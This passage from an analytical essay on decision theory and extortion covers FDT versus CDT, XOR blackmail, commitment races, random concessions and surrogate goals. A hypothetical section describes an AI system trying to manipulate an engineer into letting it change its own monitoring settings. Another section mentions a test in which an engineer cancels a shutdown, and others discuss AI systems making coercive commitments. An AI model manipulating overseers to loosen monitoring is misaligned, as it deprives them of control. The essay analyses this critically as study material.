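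Gauthier came to doubt that one should carry out a threat that has failed. Duncan MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013) uses nuclear deterrence to compare Gauthier's two theories. In 1984 Gauthier held that if intending to retaliate makes an attack less likely, it is rational to form the intention and to carry it out if the enemy attacks anyway. By 1994 he thought it rational to act on an intention only if one still expects to end up better off than if one had never formed it. A farmer who has already received a neighbor's help and returns it as promised passes this test, but a country that retaliates after an attack does not.

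Refusing blackmail is more like retaliating than returning a favour. If the letter arrives by mistake, a target who sticks to his resolve loses $1,000,000, whereas he would have lost $1,000 without that resolve. Gauthier's later test therefore seems to rule out refusing a single threat of this kind, although a policy that had already prevented many other threats might pass. MacIntosh finds the result odd in the nuclear case, because the people who most want to prevent harm are too averse to it to deter it.

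In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) credits the philosopher Mark Vorobej with raising a further difficulty for judging dispositions instead of acts. Before an attack, the best disposition is to retaliate, but once deterrence has failed, the best disposition is not to. Someone who always acts on the best disposition will therefore switch then, and an enemy can foresee this. MacIntosh's solution is to change what one wants. A person who has come to prefer retaliating has no reason to switch, and it is rational to acquire that preference while it can still prevent an attack.

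### Objections to functional decision theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published objections to functional decision theory (FDT) that he had first made as a referee for a journal, which rejected the paper he was reviewing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Schwarz imagines a person with a ruinous secret who can escape exposure by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands, but Schwarz objects that this demand has already arrived: "Not being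 blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

One reader replied that an FDT agent would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 only when the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer this accurate is possible, which is enough for an objection to a general theory of rationality. The example is a much weaker objection to refusing real threats, because nobody can predict people that accurately.

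Another reply is that the person facing the demand cannot be sure of being real. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent that refuses is, in a sense, acting as if it might exist only in the blackmailer's forecast. If it did, refusing would prevent the threat. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

William MacAskill (2019) makes an objection similar to Schwarz's in *A critique of functional decision theory*. He argues that FDT violates a basic constraint, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. The recipient of the blackmail letter knows that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, yet the FDT agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such conclusions are odd, but argue that agents who make these decisions do better overall.

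Whether functional decision theory (FDT) agents do better than causal decision theory (CDT) agents depends on which cases one compares. Schwarz points out that among people who have already received a demand, CDT agents do far better. FDT agents do better only when the comparison includes cases in which no demand arrived. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should include those cases. A board that writes rules for its staff is in much the same position.

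Even the engineer would need to know whom the agent is going to meet, since somebody might reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, because the outcome depends on how the agent decides and not on what it does. But *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a later post by Schwarz, describes a game he considers no less fair than the original. In this game, Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary version. FDT agents would take one, so they find it empty. A reader answered that in everyday life people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while predictors like this one are rare. Something similar is probably true of extortion, because an extortioner who wants money looks for people who will pay, and only someone with another motive would seek out those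 who won't.

Schwarz also gives an example, Procreation, in which following FDT makes a man's life worse. The man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents decided against children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Following FDT, he therefore has children, while a CDT agent would stay childless and be happier. Several readers called the story inconsistent, because the father had no comparable reason to have children unless the grandfather had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that the man only needs reason to believe that his father's choice was the same.

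A more technical complaint is that FDT is unfinished. An agent that will refuse has to work out what would happen if its decision procedure led to paying, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Schwarz notes that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, but they consider the problem technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. MacAskill calls the theory deeply indeterminate, and a blogger argues in the more recent *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that it is too underspecified to give any real recommendations.

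This gap is serious for anyone who wants to use FDT against real threats. A perfect simulation of the target clearly runs the target's decision procedure, but a real blackmailer relies on hunches, gossip and what similar people have done before. It is unclear how far an FDT agent should treat the blackmailer's forecast as depending on the agent's own choice. If the dependence is weak, the agent gains little by refusing.

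Schwarz thinks there is a simpler way to resist blackmail. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit to her. Refusing is then the best choice even after the threat has come, and a blackmailer who knows this stays away. The idea is close to MacIntosh's and requires no new theory of rationality, but in Mechanical Blackmail pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to the target. An organisation could produce the same effect with a large enough penalty for paying, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet, provided somebody was sure to enforce it.

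### What an institution can take from the dispute

An institution does not have to settle whether refusing is rational once a threat has arrived if it can bind itself before the extortioner decides whether to make one. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that people facing Newcomb's problem should commit in advance to taking one box if they can. Parfit likewise thinks people should acquire a useful disposition if they can, even when acting on it would be irrational. CDT and EDT agents would give something up to be bound, and UDT and FDT agents would refuse without being bound.

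Before the threat arrives, the calculation is also the same for all of these decision theories. A CDT agent deciding whether to bind itself before Mechanical Blackmail expects to lose $1,000 if it remains free to pay. If it binds itself, it expects to lose $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that the blackmailer threatens it by mistake. Binding is therefore worthwhile if the error rate is below 0.1%, which is the same threshold below which an FDT agent would refuse to pay without binding itself.

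To have this effect, the commitment must remove the later choice. Schwarz says that an agent that has bound itself no longer decides anything when the time comes and just carries out the plan. An employee who can still break a written policy may well reason as a CDT agent does once he has the letter. An institution has an advantage over a person acting alone, because one person can make the rule and another can receive the threat. If the engineer who receives the threat has no power to give in, the board doesn't have to persuade him that refusing is rational.

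The extortioner must also learn of the commitment before making the threat. One who studied how the institution behaved before it adopted the rule, and hasn't checked since, will make the threat anyway.

An institution that receives a threat before it has bound itself may still refuse to protect its reputation. The puzzles leave reputation out by treating each threat as an isolated event. A CDT agent counts the reactions of later extortioners among the consequences of giving in, so it too will refuse if it expects that doing so will prevent enough future harm. The choice between the theories matters most when the response would stay secret or the institution expects no further threats.

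## XOR blackmail, a demand with no threat behind it

A demand can look like extortion even when the person making it cannot cause the harm. In the XOR blackmail puzzle, a stranger writes to a homeowner about termites and asks for money, but she did not put the termites there and will not remove them. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) pays both here and in Mechanical Blackmail, while one that follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays only in Mechanical Blackmail.

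In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the owner has heard a rumor that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. He does not know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out, and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. She explains in it that she has sent it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The house has no termites, and the owner will pay when he gets the letter.
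- The house has termites, and the owner will not pay when he gets the letter.

She then predicts, without error, how the owner would respond to the letter, and sends it only if that response would make it true. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which in logic means one or the other but not both. The letter arrives, and the owner has to decide whether to pay.

There are four possible worlds, and the owner's disposition determines which two of them can occur.

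| Possible world | If the owner would pay | If the owner would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | Cannot occur | Loses $1,000,000 |
| Letter, no termites | Loses $1,000 | Cannot occur |
| No letter, termites | Loses $1,000,000 | Cannot occur |
| No letter, no termites | Cannot occur | Loses nothing |

An EDT agent knows the letter has come, so it looks only at the first two rows. If it pays, it must be in the world without termites and loses $1,000. If it refuses, it must be in the world with termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so it pays.

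A CDT agent refuses because the house either had termites or didn't before the predictor wrote, so paying would cost $1,000 without changing the chance of termites. A functional decision theory (FDT) agent also refuses, but it compares owners who pay with owners who refuse. Both are equally likely to have termites, but the payer also gets the letter, and loses $1,000, whenever the house is sound. If *p* is the chance of termites, a refuser loses $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and a payer loses that plus $1,000 × (1 − *p*). Levinstein and Soares charge the payer the extra $1,000 even when there are termites, although a payer with termites never gets the letter, but refusing is better under either calculation.

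CDT and FDT agents who have termites and refuse to pay disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent says that the letter would still have come and that paying would have brought its losses to $1,001,000, which implies that an infallible predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent says the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares think the CDT agent's answer comes from the same fault that makes it pay in Mechanical Blackmail.

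### What a payer loses

The puzzle began as Evidential Blackmail, in the paper by Soares and Fallenstein that also introduced Counterfactual Blackmail. The characters are again a rich AI system and a researcher who can predict it perfectly. The system has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumors. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force the executive out and cost the system $150 million. The researcher, who is known to be honest, finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and he predicts that the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't, he sends it a message asking for $100 million.

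The chance of a scandal is 0.4% whether or not the system would pay. A system that would pay loses $150 million if there is a scandal and $100 million if there isn't, an average of $0.6 million + $99.6 million = $100.2 million. A system that would refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, an average of $0.6 million.

Once the EDT agent has the message, the 0.4% doesn't affect its decision, because paying would prove that there is no scandal and refusing would prove that there is one. The agent would pay up to $150 million over a risk with an average cost of $0.6 million. Before the message, however, even an EDT agent would consider binding itself to refuse good news, worth up to $99.6 million. As in Mechanical Blackmail, the theories agree about what to do in advance.

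An imperfect predictor can also exploit an EDT agent. Suppose the predictor in the termite case promises only that exactly one of the statements fits her forecast, so she can be honest and still make mistakes. Suppose also that the rumor has a 1% chance of being true and her forecasts are right 55% of the time. Given the letter, the chance of termites is then about 0.8% if the owner pays and 1.2% if he refuses. An EDT agent values that difference at about $4,000, so it pays the $1,000. Evidential Blackmail needs a much better predictor because the demand is two-thirds of the loss. An EDT agent in that case stops paying if the researcher is wrong in more than about 1 in 500 forecasts.

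### Why this is not extortion

Extortion requires a threat, and the predictor makes none. The termites will do the same damage whatever the owner decides. In Yudkowsky's LessWrong page *termite dilemma*, the predictor states in her letter that she did not put the termites there. He objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because people don't normally call this blackmail.

In Mechanical Blackmail, paying stops the program that would ruin the target, and being known to refuse keeps the blackmailer from starting it. In XOR blackmail, neither affects whether a house has termites. If every owner in a town became known for refusing, just as many houses would have termites. The only change would be that the predictor stopped writing to owners whose houses had none.

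The two puzzles therefore support different rules. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is ruinous once the program is running, so it needs a justification, such as the threats it prevents, and it stops being the better policy if the blackmailer errs too often. The termite letter supports the rule that one should not pay for good news when paying does nothing to make it true. Refusing does the owner no harm even after the letter arrives, so he needs no reputation or precommitment to justify it, and no error rate makes paying worthwhile.

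A refuser even benefits from the predictor's honesty. Yudkowsky points out that a refuser gets the letter only if he has termites, so it is a free and valuable warning. (The predictor might send such letters to gain credibility with people who pay.) A payer who knows what the predictor is doing can learn just as much, because he gets a letter exactly when his house is sound, but he has to pay $1,000 each time.

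### Managing the news

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow takes the complaint to be that EDT favors acts that provide good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. In an example from *An odd decision theory* (Pruss, 2025), a gene causes a horrible death and also makes people very likely to choose one flavor of ice cream over another. EDT recommends avoiding that flavor, however good it tastes, even though the choice has no effect on whether a person has the gene.

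Defenders of EDT answer examples like this with an argument from the philosopher Ellery Eells. The gene presumably works by making people want the flavor. Someone who notices the craving, or "tickle", already has evidence that he carries the gene, and eating the ice cream gives him no further evidence, so he may as well eat it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this tickle defense works for an older puzzle of the same kind, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and they recommend that philosophers abandon that puzzle. *pragmatic fdt and predictors as game theory*, a recent post on the Alignment Forum, also defends EDT on this point, arguing that an agent that doesn't know about the lesion is sensible to treat the link between smoking and cancer as a reason not to smoke.

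Neither defense helps with the termite letter. The owner knows how the predictor decided whether to send it, so the cause of the correlation isn't hidden from him. Her decision also depends on what he will actually do, so even if he fully understands his own desires, paying would still show that the house is sound and refusing would show that it is infested.

A different repair, Richard Jeffrey's ratification, allows an agent to choose an act only if the act would still look best once the agent was sure it had decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say this fails too. An EDT agent that is sure it will pay believes it has no termites. When it imagines refusing, it imagines a world with termites, so paying still looks best. They think an EDT agent can escape only by assigning probability zero to paying, and then it can no longer consider paying at all. They object that a theory of choice should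 not need someone to settle the right answer for the agent beforehand.

Their argument about ratification seems to depend on what the predictor foresees. If she foresees the act, including any last-minute slip, they are right. But if she foresees only the decision, an owner who decided to pay and then failed to would still have a sound house, and would keep his $1,000. Refusing would then pass Jeffrey's test, but paying would not.

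### The ostrich

Lewis also charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", citing Newcomb's problem, in which EDT agents take only one box. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose a poor example, because FDT agents also take one box and don't do it to manage the news. XOR blackmail is better evidence for the charge, since CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case they consider stronger.

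John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they keep him in a cell for two rounds, and a light flashes in each round. The light has a 90% chance of being green if the coin landed heads, and a 90% chance of being red if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it flashes red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the choice. John now sees red, and he is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red.

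If John does not pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may already be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself, so the red light is weaker evidence and his chance of torture appears to lie between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent that fears torture much more than it values a dollar therefore pays. But the coin has already landed, and the captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. The red light is weaker evidence for payers only because they see it more often.

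Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a weak point in this reasoning at length. On one minority view about beliefs of this kind, John learns only that he sees red at least once, so paying would not lower his estimate of the danger. They avoid this problem by adding a second coin toss that makes one flash bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. The chance of torture given a dim red light is then about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't, so an EDT agent still pays.

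They prefer this case to XOR blackmail because it needs no extraordinary predictor, only John's knowledge of his own habits. John also tampers directly with the signal that worries him, so the comparison with an ostrich fits better. The tickle defense does not help, since what matters is whether he pays. They concede that requiring ratification would plausibly change the verdict, but doubt that the requirement is sound, partly because it sometimes forbids every available act.

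Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, had argued in 2021 that "ostrich-like" can mean several things. He would keep the term for a theory that told people to change their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that made everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and do not want to argue over the definition. John has still paid a dollar and is in as much danger as before, whatever one calls his choice.

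### Replies on behalf of EDT

A defender of EDT can point out that, among owners who have received a letter, all those who pay have sound houses and all those who refuse have termites. But this comparison leaves out the payers who have termites, because the predictor never writes to them. Schwarz used a similar comparison, among people who had already received a demand, to defend paying a real blackmailer. His argument is stronger because paying a real blackmailer does prevent the harm.

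*Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) suggests that an EDT agent might refuse to pay after all. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be the simulation, a possibility that Soares and Fallenstein also raised about real blackmail. The agent can't rule this out, since a simulation that could tell would be useless for predicting the real agent, so it must reason more like an updateless agent. This weakens the case for paying because the simulated agent sees a letter whether or not there are termites, so the agent can no longer conclude from seeing a letter that exactly one of the statements is true. The argument doesn't apply if the predictor uses a cruder method, such as checking a list of people who have paid before.

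A LessWrong commenter on *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* dismissed the problem, arguing that blackmail is a kind of attack and an attacker could single out the followers of any theory, so losing money to one who targets EDT agents doesn't show that EDT is wrong. But the predictor in this puzzle takes money from anyone who would pay on receiving the letter, whatever theory they follow, including a CDT agent that has misunderstood the letter. She gets nothing from anyone who would refuse.

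The size of the losses may be weaker evidence against EDT than it seems. Defenders of EDT have long argued that it must be right because its followers end up richer in Newcomb's problem, and Isaacs and Levinstein use the same kind of argument against EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but warns that such cases can be found for almost any pair of theories. The better objection to paying in response to the termite letter is that the payment achieves nothing.

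### A reassuring request

An overseer might receive a message with the same structure. Suppose an AI system with a long record of accurately forecasting both software failures and staff decisions has asked for permission to change its own monitoring settings. There is a rumor that the developer's latest release has a hidden fault, and the engineer handling the request puts the chance of this at 2%. The system then tells her that it has checked the release, and that it has sent this message only because exactly one of two things is true: either the release is sound and she will grant the request, or the release is faulty and she will not.

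Granting the request doesn't prevent faults, though it would be very reassuring to an engineer who trusts the system and might feel like the cautious choice. Suppose a thousand engineers are in her position, and 20 of their releases are faulty whatever they would decide. If all of them would grant the request, the system sends 980 messages and gains control of its monitoring each time. If all of them would refuse, it sends 20 messages and gains nothing, and the engineers who receive them know which releases to inspect.

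She should therefore decide about the monitoring settings on their merits, and have someone look for the fault. In practice she would have less reason to believe the message than the homeowner has to believe the letter, since a system trying to get the permission might send it whatever it had found. If the system had planted the fault, or was withholding a repair it could make, her answer might affect the fault, and the termite puzzle would no longer be a good guide.

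A no-concession policy would not cover the message, because the system has not threatened anyone. The developer would need a separate rule that staff must not base a decision on what that decision would reveal.

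## When the extortioner commits as well

The case for refusing assumes that the target commits first and that the extortioner then decides whether a threat is worth making. But the extortioner may also gain by committing to make threats regardless of what the target does, just as a target can gain by committing to refuse them.

Imagine a town where nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. A newly elected mayor with many secrets livestreams a session in which a hypnotist makes her unable to give in to blackmail. Would-be blackmailers give up, and soon every new mayor is hypnotized the same way. So the next candidate isn't worried about the local crime boss, who has plenty of damaging material on him. On election night he receives a video of the boss's session, in which a hypnotist compels the boss to blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor can no longer give in.

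With the payoffs used earlier, the new mayor loses 100 if he goes to the hypnotist as planned and 10 if he stays away and pays, so he stays away and the boss collects 20. The mayor could have prevented this by committing before the election to go ahead whatever the boss did. But the boss could have committed even earlier to ignore that commitment, and so on without end, so the logic doesn't favor the mayor.

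| | Target has committed to refuse | Target is free to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner has committed to threaten | Target −100, extortioner −1 | Target −10, extortioner 20 |
| Extortioner is free to hold back | Target 0, extortioner 0 | Target −10, extortioner 20 |

An extortioner who knows that the target is free to pay will threaten him even without committing, so committing gains the extortioner nothing in the right-hand column. It helps him only if the target learns of it while the target can still decide not to commit. After that, it only lowers the extortioner's payoff by 1.

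Although the logic of committing is similar for both sides, the target loses a hundred times as much as the extortioner when both have committed. An extortioner who cannot tell whether a target has committed needs only a 1-in-21 chance of being paid to come out ahead on average. A target who cannot tell whether he faces a committed extortioner should commit only if the chance of that is below 1 in 10, even if every other extortioner would then leave him alone. Committed extortioners are therefore a source of residual threats, and possibly a large one.

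### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides reason like this. It uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, because the other must then swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to be first, and if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

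Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that judge their options only by future consequences, regardless of whether somebody arranged those options maliciously. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

Which side commits first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that learns of its opponent's commitment before making its own will adapt to it. It therefore has a reason to commit before finding out, and even before thinking hard about what the opponent might do, so it will make its most important commitments when it knows least.

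Defensive commitments can go wrong in the same way. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, a standard mathematical definition of a reasonable split, and the other uses a rival definition, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into war. A no-concession policy could cause a similar conflict if an overseer and an AI developer disagreed about what counts as extortion.

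Kokotajlo argues that the problem could be worse with AI systems than among people, where threats and costly fights are fairly rare. Software can make drastic commitments by changing its own code, while people mostly can't bind themselves like that, and AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have committed to it. He is not certain that the problem is a big one. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) also expects that advanced AI systems may be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot.

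*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that agents that follow updateless or functional decision theory still need to race to commit, even though they refuse threats without binding themselves beforehand. An updateless agent avoids acting on information that would weaken its bargaining position, and its opponent's demand is such information. If two such agents meet, each ignores the other's demand, and they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other. Each will drive straight on if it thought beforehand that the other would probably swerve. Their prior expectations need not match, so both may drive on.

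DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness prevents a less serious mistake. An agent that committed hastily because it overlooked a fair compromise can still adopt it if its earlier self would have wanted that. But updatelessness does not remove the reason to keep one's demands independent of the other side's.

Martín Soto describes the underlying problem as a trade-off. A driver who responds to the other car will avoid a crash, but anyone who knows this can make him swerve. He can prevent this manipulation by ignoring the other car, but then he risks crashing. Gathering all the information and then deciding which parts to use doesn't remove the trade-off. An opponent can exploit that decision if it depends on the information, and otherwise the driver gains nothing by looking.

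### Giving in at random

Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently capable agents would not get into commitment races, because they would not reward anyone for committing first. He illustrates this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal.

Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and she thinks $5 is fair. She could reject every lower offer. Proposers who know this will offer her $5, but she gets nothing from any who offer less. She can do better by accepting unfair offers some of the time. If he offers $4, he would keep $6, so she accepts with a probability slightly under 5/6. He then averages slightly less than the $5 he would have got from an even split, while she still averages about $3.33. If he offers $1, he would keep $9, so she accepts with a probability slightly under 5/9. Binding himself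 in advance to offer $4 gains him nothing, because she responds the same way.

Mikhail Samin applies the same strategy to threats by having the target give in with a probability just low enough that the threatener doesn't gain from the threat. In his version of Chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash, while both could average 2 by tossing a coin. A driver facing someone who has committed to driving straight should swerve about 97% of the time. The bully then averages slightly less than 2, and the drivers avoid 97% of the crashes that a strict refusal would cause.

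The strategy achieves much less against the extortioner in the table, because the target has to keep the chance of giving in just under 1 in 21. When a threat arrives anyway, the target loses about 96 on average instead of 100. If the extortioner lost 20 by carrying out the threat, the target could raise the chance of giving in to just under half and would lose about 55 on average.

| Extortioner's gain if paid | His cost of carrying out the threat | Highest safe chance of giving in | Target's average loss per threat |
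|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | Just under 1 in 21 | About 96 |
| 20 | 20 | Just under 1 in 2 | About 55 |

So random concessions are useful mainly against extortioners who would hurt themselves badly, and those are also the easiest to discourage by refusing outright.

The target also has to know what the extortioner stands to gain and lose. If the target wrongly believes that the extortioner would lose 20 by carrying out the threat, and so gives in half the time, threatening him becomes very profitable. Samin advises never giving in if one knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. An overseer who receives an anonymous message is usually in that position.

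Repeated demands create another difficulty. Suppose the extortioner responds to a refusal by repeating his threat instead of carrying it out. If the target draws lots each time with a 1-in-21 chance of giving in, there is a 64% chance that he will have given in by the twenty-first demand. To keep the chance at 1 in 21, he would need to draw once and treat the result as final, however often the extortioner asks.

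A more basic objection for an overseer is that random concessions reduce the target's losses only if giving in does less harm than the carried-out threat would. That was true for the engineer in Anthropic's test, but his employer would lose more by sometimes giving in if cancelling the shutdown meant giving up control of a dangerous system.

### Threats that look like falling boulders

Under this strategy, a target responds the same way to a committed extortioner as to one who is still open to persuasion. Samin says it should respond the same way even to a stone with the word "threat" written on it. Wei Dai objects that everyone gets out of the way of a falling boulder, or a charging animal too stupid to predict what they will do. If people get out of the way of things that can't reason about them, an extortioner has an incentive to become unable to reason about them, or to appear that way.

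Samin answers that the target should consider where the boulder came from. Nobody rolled a natural boulder to get something from the person below, and refusing to move won't make boulders rarer. But an extortioner who makes himself as unstoppable as a boulder because he expects people to move has made a threat, and the target should refuse as before. The same applies to someone who sends a messenger with no authority to negotiate. The sender benefits if the target gives in, so the target's policy can still influence whether he sends anyone.

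This seems right, but the target has to be able to tell the two apart. An automated message demanding money looks the same whether its sender chose targets who were likely to pay or sent it to every address on a list. An AI system could be even harder to judge. If a quirk of training has made it threaten people regardless of whether they pay, it is much like a natural boulder, and refusing would not prevent further threats unless the developers or other systems learned from the outcome.

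Also, nobody has stated a version of updateless or functional decision theory precisely enough to derive these responses mathematically. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he doesn't know how to resolve the basic structural issue and that he was describing properties a solution should have.

### Whether the extortioner will take the policy into account

DiGiovanni's main objection to Yudkowsky's approach is that it assumes the other side will choose its policy in response to one's own. A proposer who knows he won't gain from unfair offers will make fair ones. But the responder deliberately doesn't adapt her policy to his, since that would let him exploit her, and he may avoid adapting to hers for the same reason.

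The two sides repeated the dispute in 2026 in comments on a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between advanced AI systems. Samin expected smart agents to solve the problem with the strategy described above. DiGiovanni replied that committing to threaten someone known to follow that strategy may be irrational, but the extortioner may have committed earlier, expecting the target to follow a different one.

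DiGiovanni's objection would fail if all capable agents reasoned the same way, because each could then count on the others to make fair demands. He sees little reason to expect this. Successful bargaining strategies depend on the opponent, so AI systems that have dealt with different opponents may learn to bargain differently. They may also face high-stakes negotiations before they are capable enough to agree on the theory. Soto adds that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make coordination easier. A Go player that improves will find it easier to beat a human but not a copy of itself, and agents that get better at cooperating may also get better at tricking each other.

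DiGiovanni nevertheless thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Several asymmetries favor refusal. More kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so an aggressive bargainer risks more fights. Others may also join forces against a known bully. Potential targets share an interest in refusing and can coordinate. But with the payoffs in the table, almost all of them would have to refuse before threats stopped being worth making.

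Other asymmetries favor the extortioner. He may lose almost nothing by carrying out a threat. He can choose the most frightened target and the worst moment. An AI with unusual goals may have so little to lose that it will risk a fight for a small chance of success. DiGiovanni describes an AI with goals hostile to ours, "Clippy", that is very confident its well-intentioned opponent will back down and doesn't much mind a conflict if it is wrong. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, but says this needs a separate argument.

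A strong commitment never to give in may itself provoke an attack. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann points out that such a commitment makes threateners worse off, so they may punish targets for making one, to discourage others from doing the same. The crime boss's video is an example, since it is meant to keep the mayor away from the hypnotist. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks such commitments may still be valuable.

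On balance, the symmetry objection shows that a commitment to refuse protects the target only from extortioners who learn of it before committing themselves, and that theory alone can't determine how many will. It does not show that refusing is a mistake.

### Limiting the damage

If some collisions are unavoidable, the two sides could still try to make them less destructive. Baumann proposes that a potential target adopt a surrogate goal, something it would not otherwise care about, so that extortioners will threaten that instead. In his example, Bob wants money from Alice and would threaten to kill her. Alice changes her own values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead, so if Alice refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she survives.

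She may still pay, because the sphere would be terrible by her new values. Suppose a target gives in to half of all threats and suffers the harm whenever he refuses. With the payoffs in the table, he loses an average of 55 per threat. If a surrogate goal absorbs the harm, he loses only the payments, which average 5 per threat, but the extortioner earns as much as before and has no reason to stop.

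Baumann wants Alice to be exactly as likely to give in to threats against the sphere as she was to death threats. If the new threats worked less well, Bob would go back to death threats, and if they worked better, Alice would receive more of them. Bob must also believe that her values have changed, but once they have, she has a reason to hide it, because she now dreads the sphere. People can't easily change their values, but developers might be able to build a surrogate goal into an AI system from the start. Baumann suggests doing so before trying measures that threateners would resent, such as a commitment to refuse, so that any punishment also falls on the surrogate goal.

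Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that can make them better off and leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements for players who send representatives to play a game. They asked whether players who don't know how their representatives will play could agree on new instructions that guarantee each player at least as good a result as telling the representatives to do their best.

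The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two parties negotiating over the values of a future AI system. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both have committed, so the device goes off. Suppose instead that each had added a clause under which, if the other side has the same clause and the demands still clash, both will try to seize control without doomsday devices. Both prefer this outcome to the device going off, and neither has lowered its demand or accepted the other's idea of fairness.

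A party might decline such a clause because an opponent that knows a clash will be less destructive may demand more, just as people who are insured against an accident may take more risks. DiGiovanni's Clippy refuses a similar arrangement because it expects its opponent to become bolder once the worst outcome is ruled out. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists two further obstacles. A party that declines the arrangement may bargain more aggressively against those who accept it, and two parties that both want an arrangement may insist on different versions.

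*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which agents would overcome all of these obstacles. No agent would then end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. Even in a collision, the target in the table would lose at most 10, which is what it would lose by paying. But the result assumes that each side can verify how the other would have behaved in circumstances that never arose, which is hard even for software and probably impossible for a committee of people.

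The Center on Long-Term Risk published its agenda in April 2026. It plans to test whether current AI models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to study when agents would accept such improvements. It also wants to prepare for handing some of the research over to AI. The Center expects advanced systems to use these methods by default, but worries that people or early systems will block them by accident. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for that case. In a 2026 announcement, it estimated that the field had about two and a half full-time researchers. Its list of research includes plans for 2027, though it warns that its priorities may change.

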